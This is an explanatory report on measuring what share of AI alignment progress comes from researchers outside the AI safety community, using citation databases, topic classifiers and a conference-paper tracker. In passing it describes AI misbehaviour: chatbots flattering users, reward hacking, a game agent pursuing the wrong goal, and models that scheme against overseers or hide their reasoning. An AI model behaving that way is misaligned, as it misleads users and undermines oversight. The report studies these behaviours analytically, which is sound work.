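# Measuring how much AI alignment progress comes from outside the AI safety community

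## The question and the background it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from making systems more capable, because alignment concerns what a system pursues more than how well it pursues it. A chess program that plays badly is weak, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings during training is misaligned, however capable it is. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, says they may be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

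A fairly small community of researchers works mainly on alignment. But people in robotics, computer vision and other fields also work on getting machines to do what their users want, often without calling it alignment, and some of what they find helps with alignment. How much of the progress comes from them depends a good deal on who is counted and what progress means.

### The safety community and its neighbours

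The worry that machines might escape human control is older than any community organised around it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a 1960 essay, which *Contesting AI Safety* (Tech Policy Press) discusses. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

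The organised effort began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden and colleagues, the institute first planned to build safe advanced AI itself, later turned to studying the dangers, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. That institute says the ideas it helped to start include AI alignment, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, as neural networks were starting to succeed at one task after another, and money and recruits followed.

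As the AI safety community grew, its work also changed. Before 2014 most of it was theory, much of it about idealised agents that maximise some quantity. Afterwards many researchers turned to experiments on neural networks, using the same tools as everyone else in machine learning. This is one reason it is hard to say who belongs to the community.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They locate its culture in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its organisations, described in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* from the online publication Transformer, include research teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind; non-profits such as Redwood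 Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the abilities of the most advanced models; university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley; and training programmes such as MATS, which pair newcomers with mentors. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into what it calls navigating transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. A good part of the community's discussion takes place on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers often publish first and sometimes publish nowhere else.

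People outside the AI safety community work on alignment mostly because their own projects fail otherwise. A firm that sells warehouse robots needs them to put the box where the customer wanted it, and a carmaker needs a camera system that still recognises a pedestrian in snow. Burden and colleagues relate a more general argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that understanding what an operator wants is part of what people mean by intelligence in a machine, so progress on capability and progress on alignment are partly linked. Benchmarks that safety researchers built to catch harmful side effects are in turn useful to people who design self-driving cars.

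Official documents show the same overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a chapter on building trustworthy systems that runs from specification and validation through design to verification. Software engineers have long used these terms for deciding what a program should do and checking that it does it. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include people from Apollo Research, but also from the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Maastricht University, so being named on a safety document is weak evidence that someone belongs to the safety community. A separate "AI ethics" community concentrates on the harms that AI systems already cause. Ahmed and colleagues note that many people see it as the safety community's opponent.

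The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and finds that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that do not fit this view. This report therefore has to stipulate some definitions. The safety community means the researchers who identify with, work for or take funding from the organised effort to make advanced AI safe. Studies test for membership differently, so the test has to be stated each time. Work is inside the community if it was done by people who were members at the time, and outside if it was done by people who were not. An alignment-relevant result is a method, finding or concept that helps make AI systems act as intended, whatever the researchers were trying to do.

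### The research areas that recur

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. It is hard to specify a reward that captures the real goal, so designers usually settle for something easy to measure that roughly tracks it. The system may then raise the measure in ways that do nothing for the goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

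One response is reward learning, in which the system infers the reward from what people do or say they prefer, so the designer doesn't have to write it by hand. Imitation learning skips the reward. The system watches demonstrations, such as a person steering a car, and learns to produce the same action in the same situation. When something new happens, a system that has inferred the driver's goal can, in principle, look for another way to reach it, while a pure imitator has only the driver's past actions to go on.

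Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reward learning followed by reinforcement learning. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices, a separate program called the reward model learns to score answers. In the usual form, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. The reward model only approximates what people want, so reward hacking is still possible, as with the flattering chatbot.

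Robustness means that a system keeps working as intended when conditions differ from those in training, or when somebody is trying to break it. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent was still skilled at the game but pursued the wrong goal.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. For example, researchers have traced groups of artificial neurons that respond to curves or dog heads. They hope that similar work could expose a system that only pretends to pursue the goal its trainers set.

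Researchers both inside and outside the AI safety community work in each of these areas. For example, a paper on making a car's camera harder to fool is a robustness paper even if its authors have never heard of alignment.

### Papers, influence and value

"The outside share of alignment progress" can mean at least three things. It can be the fraction of alignment-relevant papers that outsiders wrote. It can be the fraction of influence on later alignment work that came from outside papers, which is usually estimated roughly from citations. Or it can be the fraction of value, meaning how much of the improvement in our ability to align AI systems came from outside.

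Paper counts, citation counts and judges' valuations can give very different estimates of the outside share, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a field has produced 100 alignment-relevant papers, 80 by outsiders and 20 by members of the safety community. Later alignment papers cite each outside paper 5 times and each inside paper 30 times. A panel of judges values each outside paper at a twentieth of an inside paper, because the outside authors were aiming at something else.

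| | Outside | Inside | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Citations from later alignment papers | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Units of value | 4 | 20 | 17% |

Readers will conclude that outsiders do most of the alignment work if they read only the top row, or that outsiders hardly matter if they read only the bottom row.

The value figure is also the least stable. Suppose the judges learn that one of the 80 outside papers contains a method that every AI company now relies on, and they raise its value from 0.05 units to 40. The outside share of value rises from 17% to 69%, although the paper and citation counts stay the same. If research value is this concentrated, a value share may depend on how the judges rate a few papers.

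The 40 units may overstate the paper's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If somebody else would have found the method a year later, the paper's contribution is that people could use the method a year earlier. The same applies to papers from inside the AI safety community. Counting papers or citations can't determine the counterfactual contribution of either kind of paper.

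### What the records contain

Three kinds of data bear on the question. Citation data record which papers cite which others. Co-authorship data record who wrote papers with whom, and a network drawn from them can show whether the safety community is isolated from other researchers. Text data are the words in titles, abstracts or whole papers, and they can reveal that two groups work on the same thing even when neither cites the other. This seems to happen in interpretability, where, according to Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers "reinvent" existing methods.

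The broadest open data source is OpenAlex, a free catalogue run by a non-profit of the same name. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* put its size at 328.8 million works in October 2026, each linked to its authors, their institutions, its funders and its topics. The catalogue treats a preprint and its published version as one work if they share an identifier, and otherwise tries to match them by title and author names. It matches references in a similar way but, according to OpenAlex's *Citations*, drops any reference to a work it does not hold. A forum post missing from the catalogue can therefore influence a dozen papers and show no citations, which will tend to understate the safety community's influence. OpenAlex also publishes a citation score that divides a paper's citations by the average for works of the same type, year and subfield, which helps somewhat when comparing papers from large and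 small fields.

Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, holds all three sorts of data in one place. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades et al., 2023) reports that it had about 205 million papers, 80 million authors and 2.4 billion citations in January 2023. Its software also classifies citations as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. This helps because a simple citation count gives a paper cited out of politeness the same weight as one that the citing paper could not have existed without. Full text was available for only about 810,000 of the 9.7 million computer science papers.

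Semantic Scholar's software has to work out which papers by "J. Wang" belong to the same person. It groups similar names, scores how alike the records are and then clusters them. Errors distort a network, because merging two people creates a false link between communities and splitting one person in two can hide a real one. Semantic Scholar also publishes embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar papers near each other. These are computed from titles and abstracts, but Kinney and colleagues explain that their model learned to put papers closer together when one cites the other. The embeddings are therefore not independent of citations, which limits their use for finding influence that citations miss.

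The dblp bibliography covers only computer science, with more than 8 million publications by September 2025, but people check its records. In *Institutions as first-class citizens*, dblp announced that it now also records where authors worked when they wrote a paper. A test of membership "at the time of the work" requires this information, at least for people whose membership can be determined from their employer.

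Most large AI conferences handle submissions through the website OpenReview. It received more than 278,000 papers in 2025, according to *A Message from AI Research Leaders*, an appeal for donations by Pineau, Precup and colleagues (2025). When a conference makes its reviews public, readers can see what experts thought a paper added before anyone knew how often it would be cited. Many conferences still keep reviews and scores private, according to *Paper Copilot* (2025), so this evidence is available for only some venues.

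### Why anyone wants the number

Effective altruist donors favor problems that few others are working on, because an extra person or dollar should achieve more there. Alignment has long looked like such a problem. In 2023 Burden and colleagues wrote that "only hundreds of people" worked on preventing AI from threatening humanity's existence, and called this an extreme shortfall. But a headcount of the safety community leaves out any contributions from outside it.

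The omission could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 people work on alignment inside the community, and that 10,000 people outside it each contribute a twentieth as much as an insider. The outsiders then add the equivalent of 500 insiders, for an effective workforce of 900. If every doubling of effort brings the same gain, one more insider adds only four-ninths as much as they would if the 400 insiders were the whole workforce.

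Leaving outside work out of the count could also be harmless. Those 500 notional workers may all be working on problems that companies would solve anyway for commercial reasons, while the problems the safety community worries about most still have 400 people on them. A funder who saw the larger figure and moved on to another cause would then be making a mistake. So the size of the outside share matters less than which problems the outside work helps with, and a useful estimate has to cover both.

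Any estimate of how much alignment progress comes from outside has to start with rules for who is outside and what counts as progress, since every later figure depends on them. Sorting safety papers by who wrote them then gives a share of papers. To measure influence, one can follow citations, then co-authors and people who change jobs, and then shared ideas in the text of papers that do not cite each other. One can also work backwards from a technique in use today to the research behind it. Evaluators of defence and medical research have done this for decades, and their experience is useful to have before trying it on alignment. It makes sense to put a range on the outside share, and to ask what a funder or a researcher should do differently because of it, only after all these steps.

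## Deciding who counts as outside and what counts as progress

Defensible definitions of "outside" and "progress" can put the outside share of papers anywhere from zero to about 99%. There is no single right definition of either, so it helps to know which choices produce the extremes before looking at any measurement.

### Who is inside

The simplest rule counts a paper as inside if any author is affiliated with an organisation on a list of safety organisations. Riedel and Deibel drew up such a list for the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which they released in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their 17 organisations included small groups such as MIRI, but also DeepMind and OpenAI, which do plenty of research unrelated to safety. Under a rule like this, a DeepMind employee who makes image classifiers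 more robust for commercial reasons counts as inside, while a doctoral student at an ordinary university who took up the same topic out of worry about advanced AI counts as outside.

A researcher who commented on the database found a nearly controlled comparison in two robustness papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included AugMix, which had co-authors at DeepMind. It omitted the other paper, on corrupted images, which had no DeepMind co-authors but had four times as many citations.

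A funder rule instead uses the funding listed in a paper's acknowledgements. It picks up academics whom an employer rule misses, but also people who get money from many sources besides a safety donor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has eleven authors. One, an academic at Cornell Tech, had support from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both donors to AI safety, and also from Mastercard and a Microsoft fellowship. Another lists nine funders, including the US National Science Foundation, Google and OpenAI, so someone also has to decide whether OpenAI is a safety funder. The whole paper counts as inside the community if one safety grant is enough, but only one-eleventh of it does if the authors share credit equally and only the Cornell Tech academic counts as a member.

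Acknowledgements are also incomplete. Riedel and Deibel mention that BERI, one of the organisations on their list, doesn't require the researchers it supports to thank it in print, so classifying work by funder can miss some inside work. It can also count ordinary capability work as inside, because researchers have a reason to describe such work as safety work when they apply to donors who care about safety, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing*.

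One could ask researchers whether they belong to the AI safety community. Their answers are more direct evidence of identity than their employers or grants, but depend on how the label affects them. Some researchers avoid mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances, a problem that Riedel and Deibel tried to allow for. Where the label brings jobs and grants, people will be quicker to adopt it. A survey in 2026 is also a poor guide to how somebody saw themselves in 2015. The motives stated in a paper's introduction are unreliable for similar reasons, since careful people leave their worries out and others add a sentence about safety to a paper they would have written anyway.

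The last option is to use networks, counting as inside anyone who mostly writes with, or cites, known members of the safety community. This needs only a few names to start from. But if a roboticist's work is useful to the safety community, safety researchers will cite it and some will want to collaborate, so the roboticist gradually comes to count as inside because the work was influential. A study that measures influence through citations or co-authorship therefore shouldn't use those same links to decide who is inside.

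The rules can classify the same work differently, as three invented cases show. A roboticist published a paper in 2015 on moving a robot arm so that people can tell what it is about to do, and in 2024 took over an AI company's safety team. A professor who considers herself a computer vision researcher has eight grants, one of them from a safety donor. An engineer on an AI company's product team uses human feedback to make a chatbot follow instructions, regards this as product work, and often writes papers with the safety team.

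| Rule | Roboticist in 2015 | Professor with one safety grant | Company engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Outside | Outside | Inside if the whole company is on the list |
| Funder | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Self-description | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Stated motive | Outside | Inside if the grant application counts as a statement | Outside |
| Network | Outside | Outside | Inside |

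The roboticist counts as outside under every rule that uses 2015 data. A search based on people's current jobs would count the 2015 paper as inside work, and a network drawn from all years at once could do the same. The estimate would then miss the kind of contribution it should find. Hendrycks is a real example, because he was at the Center for AI Safety by 2024 and a search by current employer would count all his earlier papers as inside work. Taking each author's affiliation from the paper itself avoids this.

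The engineer is harder to classify. AI companies employ many people who do this sort of work, so whether they all count as inside or outside could change the result a good deal. It is probably best to treat company product teams as a separate group and report the outside share with and without them.

In this report, a researcher belongs to the AI safety community if they meet any one of three conditions, on identity, employer or funding. This makes the community larger, and the outside share smaller, than requiring all three would. As an invented example, suppose that 22 of 100 alignment-relevant papers meet at least one condition and 5 meet all three. The outside share is then 78% if one condition is enough and 95% if all three are required. The rule for deciding which papers are alignment-relevant can change the share much more.

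### What happens if motive decides relevance

Riedel and Deibel included a paper in their database only if concern about transformative AI directly motivated it and it made a substantive contribution. They excluded papers that would probably have been written without that concern. This restriction made practical sense because they wanted to help donors compare safety organisations, and there were far too many papers that were merely relevant to safety, such as the large literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

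If insiders are defined as people motivated by safety, and only safety-motivated papers count as alignment progress, then no outside paper can count. The outside share is zero by definition, however useful the work of roboticists and vision researchers has been.

Sorting the authors by employer instead gives an outside share above zero, but not a very informative one. For 2019, the database had 92 technical safety papers in conventional formats, 73 of them from the listed organisations, which makes the outside share 21%. For 2020, the figures were 82 and 50, or 39%. But the outside papers are by people who share the community's concerns and work elsewhere. Riedel and Deibel also didn't search systematically beyond the listed organisations, and they could not explain why the number of technical papers fell in 2020, so I wouldn't read much into the rise in the outside share.

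In the comments under the database, the researcher who raised the Hendrycks papers, and whose own work was in the database, also asked about two papers on verification from Zico Kolter's group. Verification means mathematically guaranteeing that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. Riedel added all of these papers for the time being, but expected to drop them at the next review. He called the Hendrycks papers borderline because he thought they would exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The researcher answered that about half of DeepMind's papers in the database would then have to go too, since they were on nearly the same topics and some followed up on the Kolter group's work. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them.

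The researcher then argued that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification and failed to interest other academics, their papers would surely have been included. Instead, two early papers by academics had made verification an active field, and that success now counted against including it. Riedel replied that, to be consistent, he would exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers too. He said he would like to include early papers that opened up an important line of work, but as a layman running a side project, he couldn't tell which ones those were.

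Riedel's rule suited a catalogue that two people had to maintain in their spare time. But for estimating outside contributions, the researcher's objection is decisive, because a result can help with alignment whatever its authors intended. Their motives are still worth recording because they affect the discount factor used to convert papers into value.

### Counting by topic

An alternative is to count every paper on a relevant topic, as the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, does. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, reward specification, bias and coordination between people and machines, but excludes general improvements in accuracy and most work on privacy. Analysts labelled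 a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules, based on keywords and other clues, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It used the labels from these rules to train a classifier, which it ran on the English-language AI articles in its collection.

According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, this method found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles altogether. Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua universities produced the most articles, and the car parts maker Robert Bosch produced 93. No organisation devoted to AI safety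 is in the top ten.

Narrow definitions give far smaller totals. The whole TAI database had about 930 items, and a 2026 tracker of large AI conferences listed 2,328 safety papers. The safety organisations on Riedel and Deibel's list produced about 360 conventional papers from 2016 to 2020. Even if all of those were among ETO's 30,000, they would make up 1.2% of the total, and the outside share would be nearly 99%. The periods don't quite match and the list of organisations is incomplete, but ten times as many inside papers would still leave the outside share at 88%.

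ETO's successive updates do not form a consistent series. The American share fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over windows that mostly overlap. The last two shares imply that the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 when 2024 replaced 2018 in the window. The number should have risen, since American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The cause is probably a change in the underlying data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations. Anyone sorting papers by employer could mistake such a revision for a change in who does the work.

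*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), relied more on manual review. Toner and Acharya started from a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by citation. They found 42 clusters using keywords such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" and "inverse reinforcement learning", then cut these to 13 by looking at the titles. They next read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each cluster and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research.

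| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant, by the estimates for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 72% or 63% |

Reward learning has two figures because the main text and the appendix give different estimates for two of its clusters. For one cluster, the estimates are 81% and 56%. The gap amounts to only about 350 of 15,000 papers, but an error in reward learning matters more than its size suggests because much of the outside work on alignment is likely to be there.

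All the reward-learning clusters fell within research on how people and robots interact. Toner and Acharya thought much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and they found reward learning an awkward fit for "AI safety". They kept imitation learning as a borderline case, although many of the papers did little to help machines learn richer goals. Leaving it out would have put most of a 2,252-paper cluster in doubt. They discarded a 539-paper cluster that included work on robot motions that let people infer what the robot will do next. The invented roboticist's 2015 paper would probably have been in that cluster, and so would have been excluded before anyone asked whether its author was inside or outside the AI safety community.

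### Counting by use, or by expert opinion

A paper's topic is a crude guide to whether it counts as progress, because a paper on robustness can be useless and one on another subject can turn out to be essential. One remedy is to count only results that developers have adopted in real systems. This excludes the thousands of papers that nobody built on, and it avoids having to judge authors' motives. But it favours old results over new ones, and companies don't publish everything they use. It also favours work on problems that hurt sales today. Developers may not use a method for detecting systems that hide their goals until such systems are common, which would be late to start looking for one. Since much of the safety community's work is about future systems, an adoption rule will tend to raise the share of progress credited to outsiders.

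Experts can give credit for promising work as well as work already in use, but they have allegiances. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research, even when they would have considered the same paper ordinary capability research if others had written it. If raters do this, they will judge papers from inside the community relevant because of who wrote them. So raters should see the text without names and affiliations, and the panel should include people from outside the community. Hiding the names won't always work, since specialists can often guess who wrote a paper, but it removes the easiest way to judge a paper by its source.

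### Progress towards which goal

Experts without allegiances could still disagree, because they want different things from AI. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three goals that researchers call alignment. Task Reliability means that a system does what its users or developers want. Social Judiciousness means that a system doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society in the setting where people use it. Takeover Avoidance means that a powerful system doesn't pursue ends that people would find terrible. An engineer at a company who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing alignment in the Task Reliability sense, even if a specialist in Takeover Avoidance might not call it alignment.

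The main example is hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. A method that reduces it counts as progress for Task Reliability, and also for Social Judiciousness if it limits misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover may see a possible harm, because a more competent system could also be better at scheming against the people who oversee it. Similarly, training a model to write out reasoning that looks acceptable can improve its visible behaviour, but the model may learn to hide what it is doing.

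One objection is that these goals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve all of them. But they argue that even testing by outside evaluators, which nearly everyone supports, can go wrong if an auditor checks for demographic bias when the real worry is a system that copies itself. They also think that anyone who claims the goals are broadly compatible should have to show it. That seems fair, but their own claim that the goals conflict needs evidence too. They argue from examples and leave open how often reducing hallucinations makes a model better at scheming, so their paper doesn't establish how large the conflict is.

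The choice of goal affects the count as long as different goals select different papers, which they clearly do. Suppose a corpus contains 50 papers on hallucination, 30 on social bias and 20 on detecting deception, and outsiders wrote 45, 28 and 6 of them respectively. The outside share is 79% across all 100 papers, 90% for the hallucination papers and 30% for the deception papers. Someone who cares mainly about AI takeover would learn very little from the 79% figure.

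### Progress that comes with scale

Safety benchmarks are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. Counting any result that raises these scores as progress would avoid this judgement, but it risks counting gains in general capability as progress on safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues combined chat models' results on a dozen tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then calculated its rank correlation with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order, zero means that the orders are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

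| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Robustness to difficult natural images | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Used to study oversight of very capable AI | 77.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
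| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For ImageNet-A, a test for vision models, capability means accuracy on ordinary images. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as progress on safety.

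If a rising TruthfulQA score counts as alignment progress, then so does nearly everything that made models bigger and better, and the outside share of value approaches 100%. A stricter rule would count only work that improves safety more than it improves capability. This would exclude some outside work, such as some robustness research, but it would also count against scalable oversight, which tries to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues note that scalable oversight was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and drew little interest elsewhere. Scores on both of the datasets they tested for it tracked capability closely.

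The finding is limited because a correlation across many models doesn't show what happens when somebody applies a new method to one model. A method could make a given model much more truthful even though bigger models are also more truthful. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model fixed, but expected them to stop doing so once a benchmark became popular.

Later work has mostly supported the warning and complicated it. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were each more strongly related to capability than to other tests with the same label, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones were distinct skills, and models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. The patterns held for models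 released before and after October 2024. The scoring method was also a better predictor of which tests agreed than the concept they were meant to measure.

The choice of score can matter just as much within a single benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models. Part of the problem may be that designers don't clearly define safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the tests it reviewed explicitly base their definitions or measures on an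 established framework, external regulations or social standards.

Benchmarks can still provide evidence of relevance if the comparison is strict enough. The treated model should do better than an untreated version of the same model on more than one safety test, and most of the gain should not come from better general ability.

### Choices to fix before collecting data

Researchers should write down their rules for who counts as outside and what counts as progress before they see the results. Otherwise, they can find a reason to prefer the rule that gives the answer they expected.

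1. **Quantity.** Decide whether the study estimates the outside share of papers, influence or value.
2. **Membership.** Publish the list of safety organisations and funders, with dates, and say whether one sign of membership is enough. For large companies, say whether the list covers everyone or only the safety team.
3. **Date.** Judge membership when the first public version of a paper appeared. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was online by 2017 but came out formally in 2020, and its authors could have changed jobs in between.
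4. **Mixed papers.** Choose between counting a paper as inside if any author is a member, if most are, or in proportion to the number of members.
5. **Goal.** Say which meaning of alignment applies. If there are several, keep a separate tally for each.
6. **Relevance.** Choose topic, adoption, expert rating or a stated combination, and don't let authors' motives or employers affect it.
7. **Borderline topics.** Rule on imitation learning, adversarial examples, fairness and general reductions in error before seeing who wrote the papers.
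8. **Coverage.** Name the database and freeze one version of it. Decide what to do about forum posts and papers in languages other than English.
9. **Checking.** Have two people classify the same random sample independently, and publish how often they disagree.
10. **Alternatives.** Pick at least one other membership rule and one other relevance rule in advance, and report the outside share under every combination.

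## Counting safety papers by who wrote them

The simplest way to estimate the outside share is to collect papers, pick out the ones about safety, look up who wrote them, and divide the number with no tie to the safety community by the total number of safety papers. Picking out the safety papers used to take the most work, because somebody had to read every abstract. Language models have made this step very cheap. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) put the cost at about a twentieth of a cent per abstract in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*. At that price, screening 55,794 abstracts would cost about $28.

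A 2026 tracker of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the share of safety papers that come from outside the AI safety community.

### The conference tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, reports the tracker's results. It covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the AI safety category, which was for work on misalignment and the most advanced systems.

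| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, so any figure for the whole period mostly describes those two years.

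The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics and a score for how centrally it addresses safety. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Some topics that the safety community cares about a great deal had few papers, with 34 on scheming and deception and only 9 on control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

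A second count shows similar growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three, and found 2,182 on safety. Their share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the tracker. The two counts share many papers and define safety in similar ways, so their agreement mainly shows that the growth doesn't depend on one team's prompt.

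The tracker's team searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. The team could get the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of them had a confirmed link to a name on the list. The other 1,700, or about 74%, had none and were counted as outside work.

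The outside share also seems to be rising. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose text the team could retrieve, so the outside share rose from 44% to 84%. Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, since reclassifying one of them moves the share by 11 points. Subtracting 2026 from the totals gives a more reliable baseline of roughly 450 linked papers out of 1,350 for all the earlier years, or an outside share of about 67%. The rise from 67% to 84% is still large, though part of it could come from the list of organisations, because hand-compiled lists tend to miss the newest groups. The number of linked papers has also grown, so the safety community is publishing more at these conferences, but everyone else's output is growing faster.

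### Correcting for errors

The team estimates that its search missed around 10% of affiliations, for example when a paper credits a mentor deep in an appendix. If the 600 linked papers are 90% of the real number, that number is about 667, and the outside share falls from 74% to 71%.

Mistakes by the classifier could matter more. Safety papers are rare, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the many other papers as safety can produce a lot of false positives. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, where they estimate how often Pinterest users see posts that break the rules. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the flagged posts break no rule.

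The correction needs two rates. Let r be the fraction of real safety papers that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other papers that it wrongly flags. If N is the number of papers and T the number that are really about safety, then

flagged papers = r × T + f × (N − T)

and therefore

T = (flagged papers − f × N) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Suppose the classifier flags every safety paper and 1% of the others. Then T is (2,328 − 558) / 0.99, or about 1,788. The other 540 of the 2,328 flagged papers, or 23%, are false positives.

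If the same fraction of the 2,300 papers with full text are false positives, about 1,766 real safety papers remain. If we also assume that none of the false positives has a link to the safety community, all 600 linked papers stay in the count and the outside share falls to 66%. Making both corrections lowers it to 62%.

| Assumption | Outside share, 2019–2026 | Outside share, 2026 only |
|---|---|---|
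| No errors | 74% | 84% |
| Search missed 10% of links | 71% | 83% |
| 1% of other papers wrongly flagged, all outside | 66% | 82% |
| Both | 62% | 80% |

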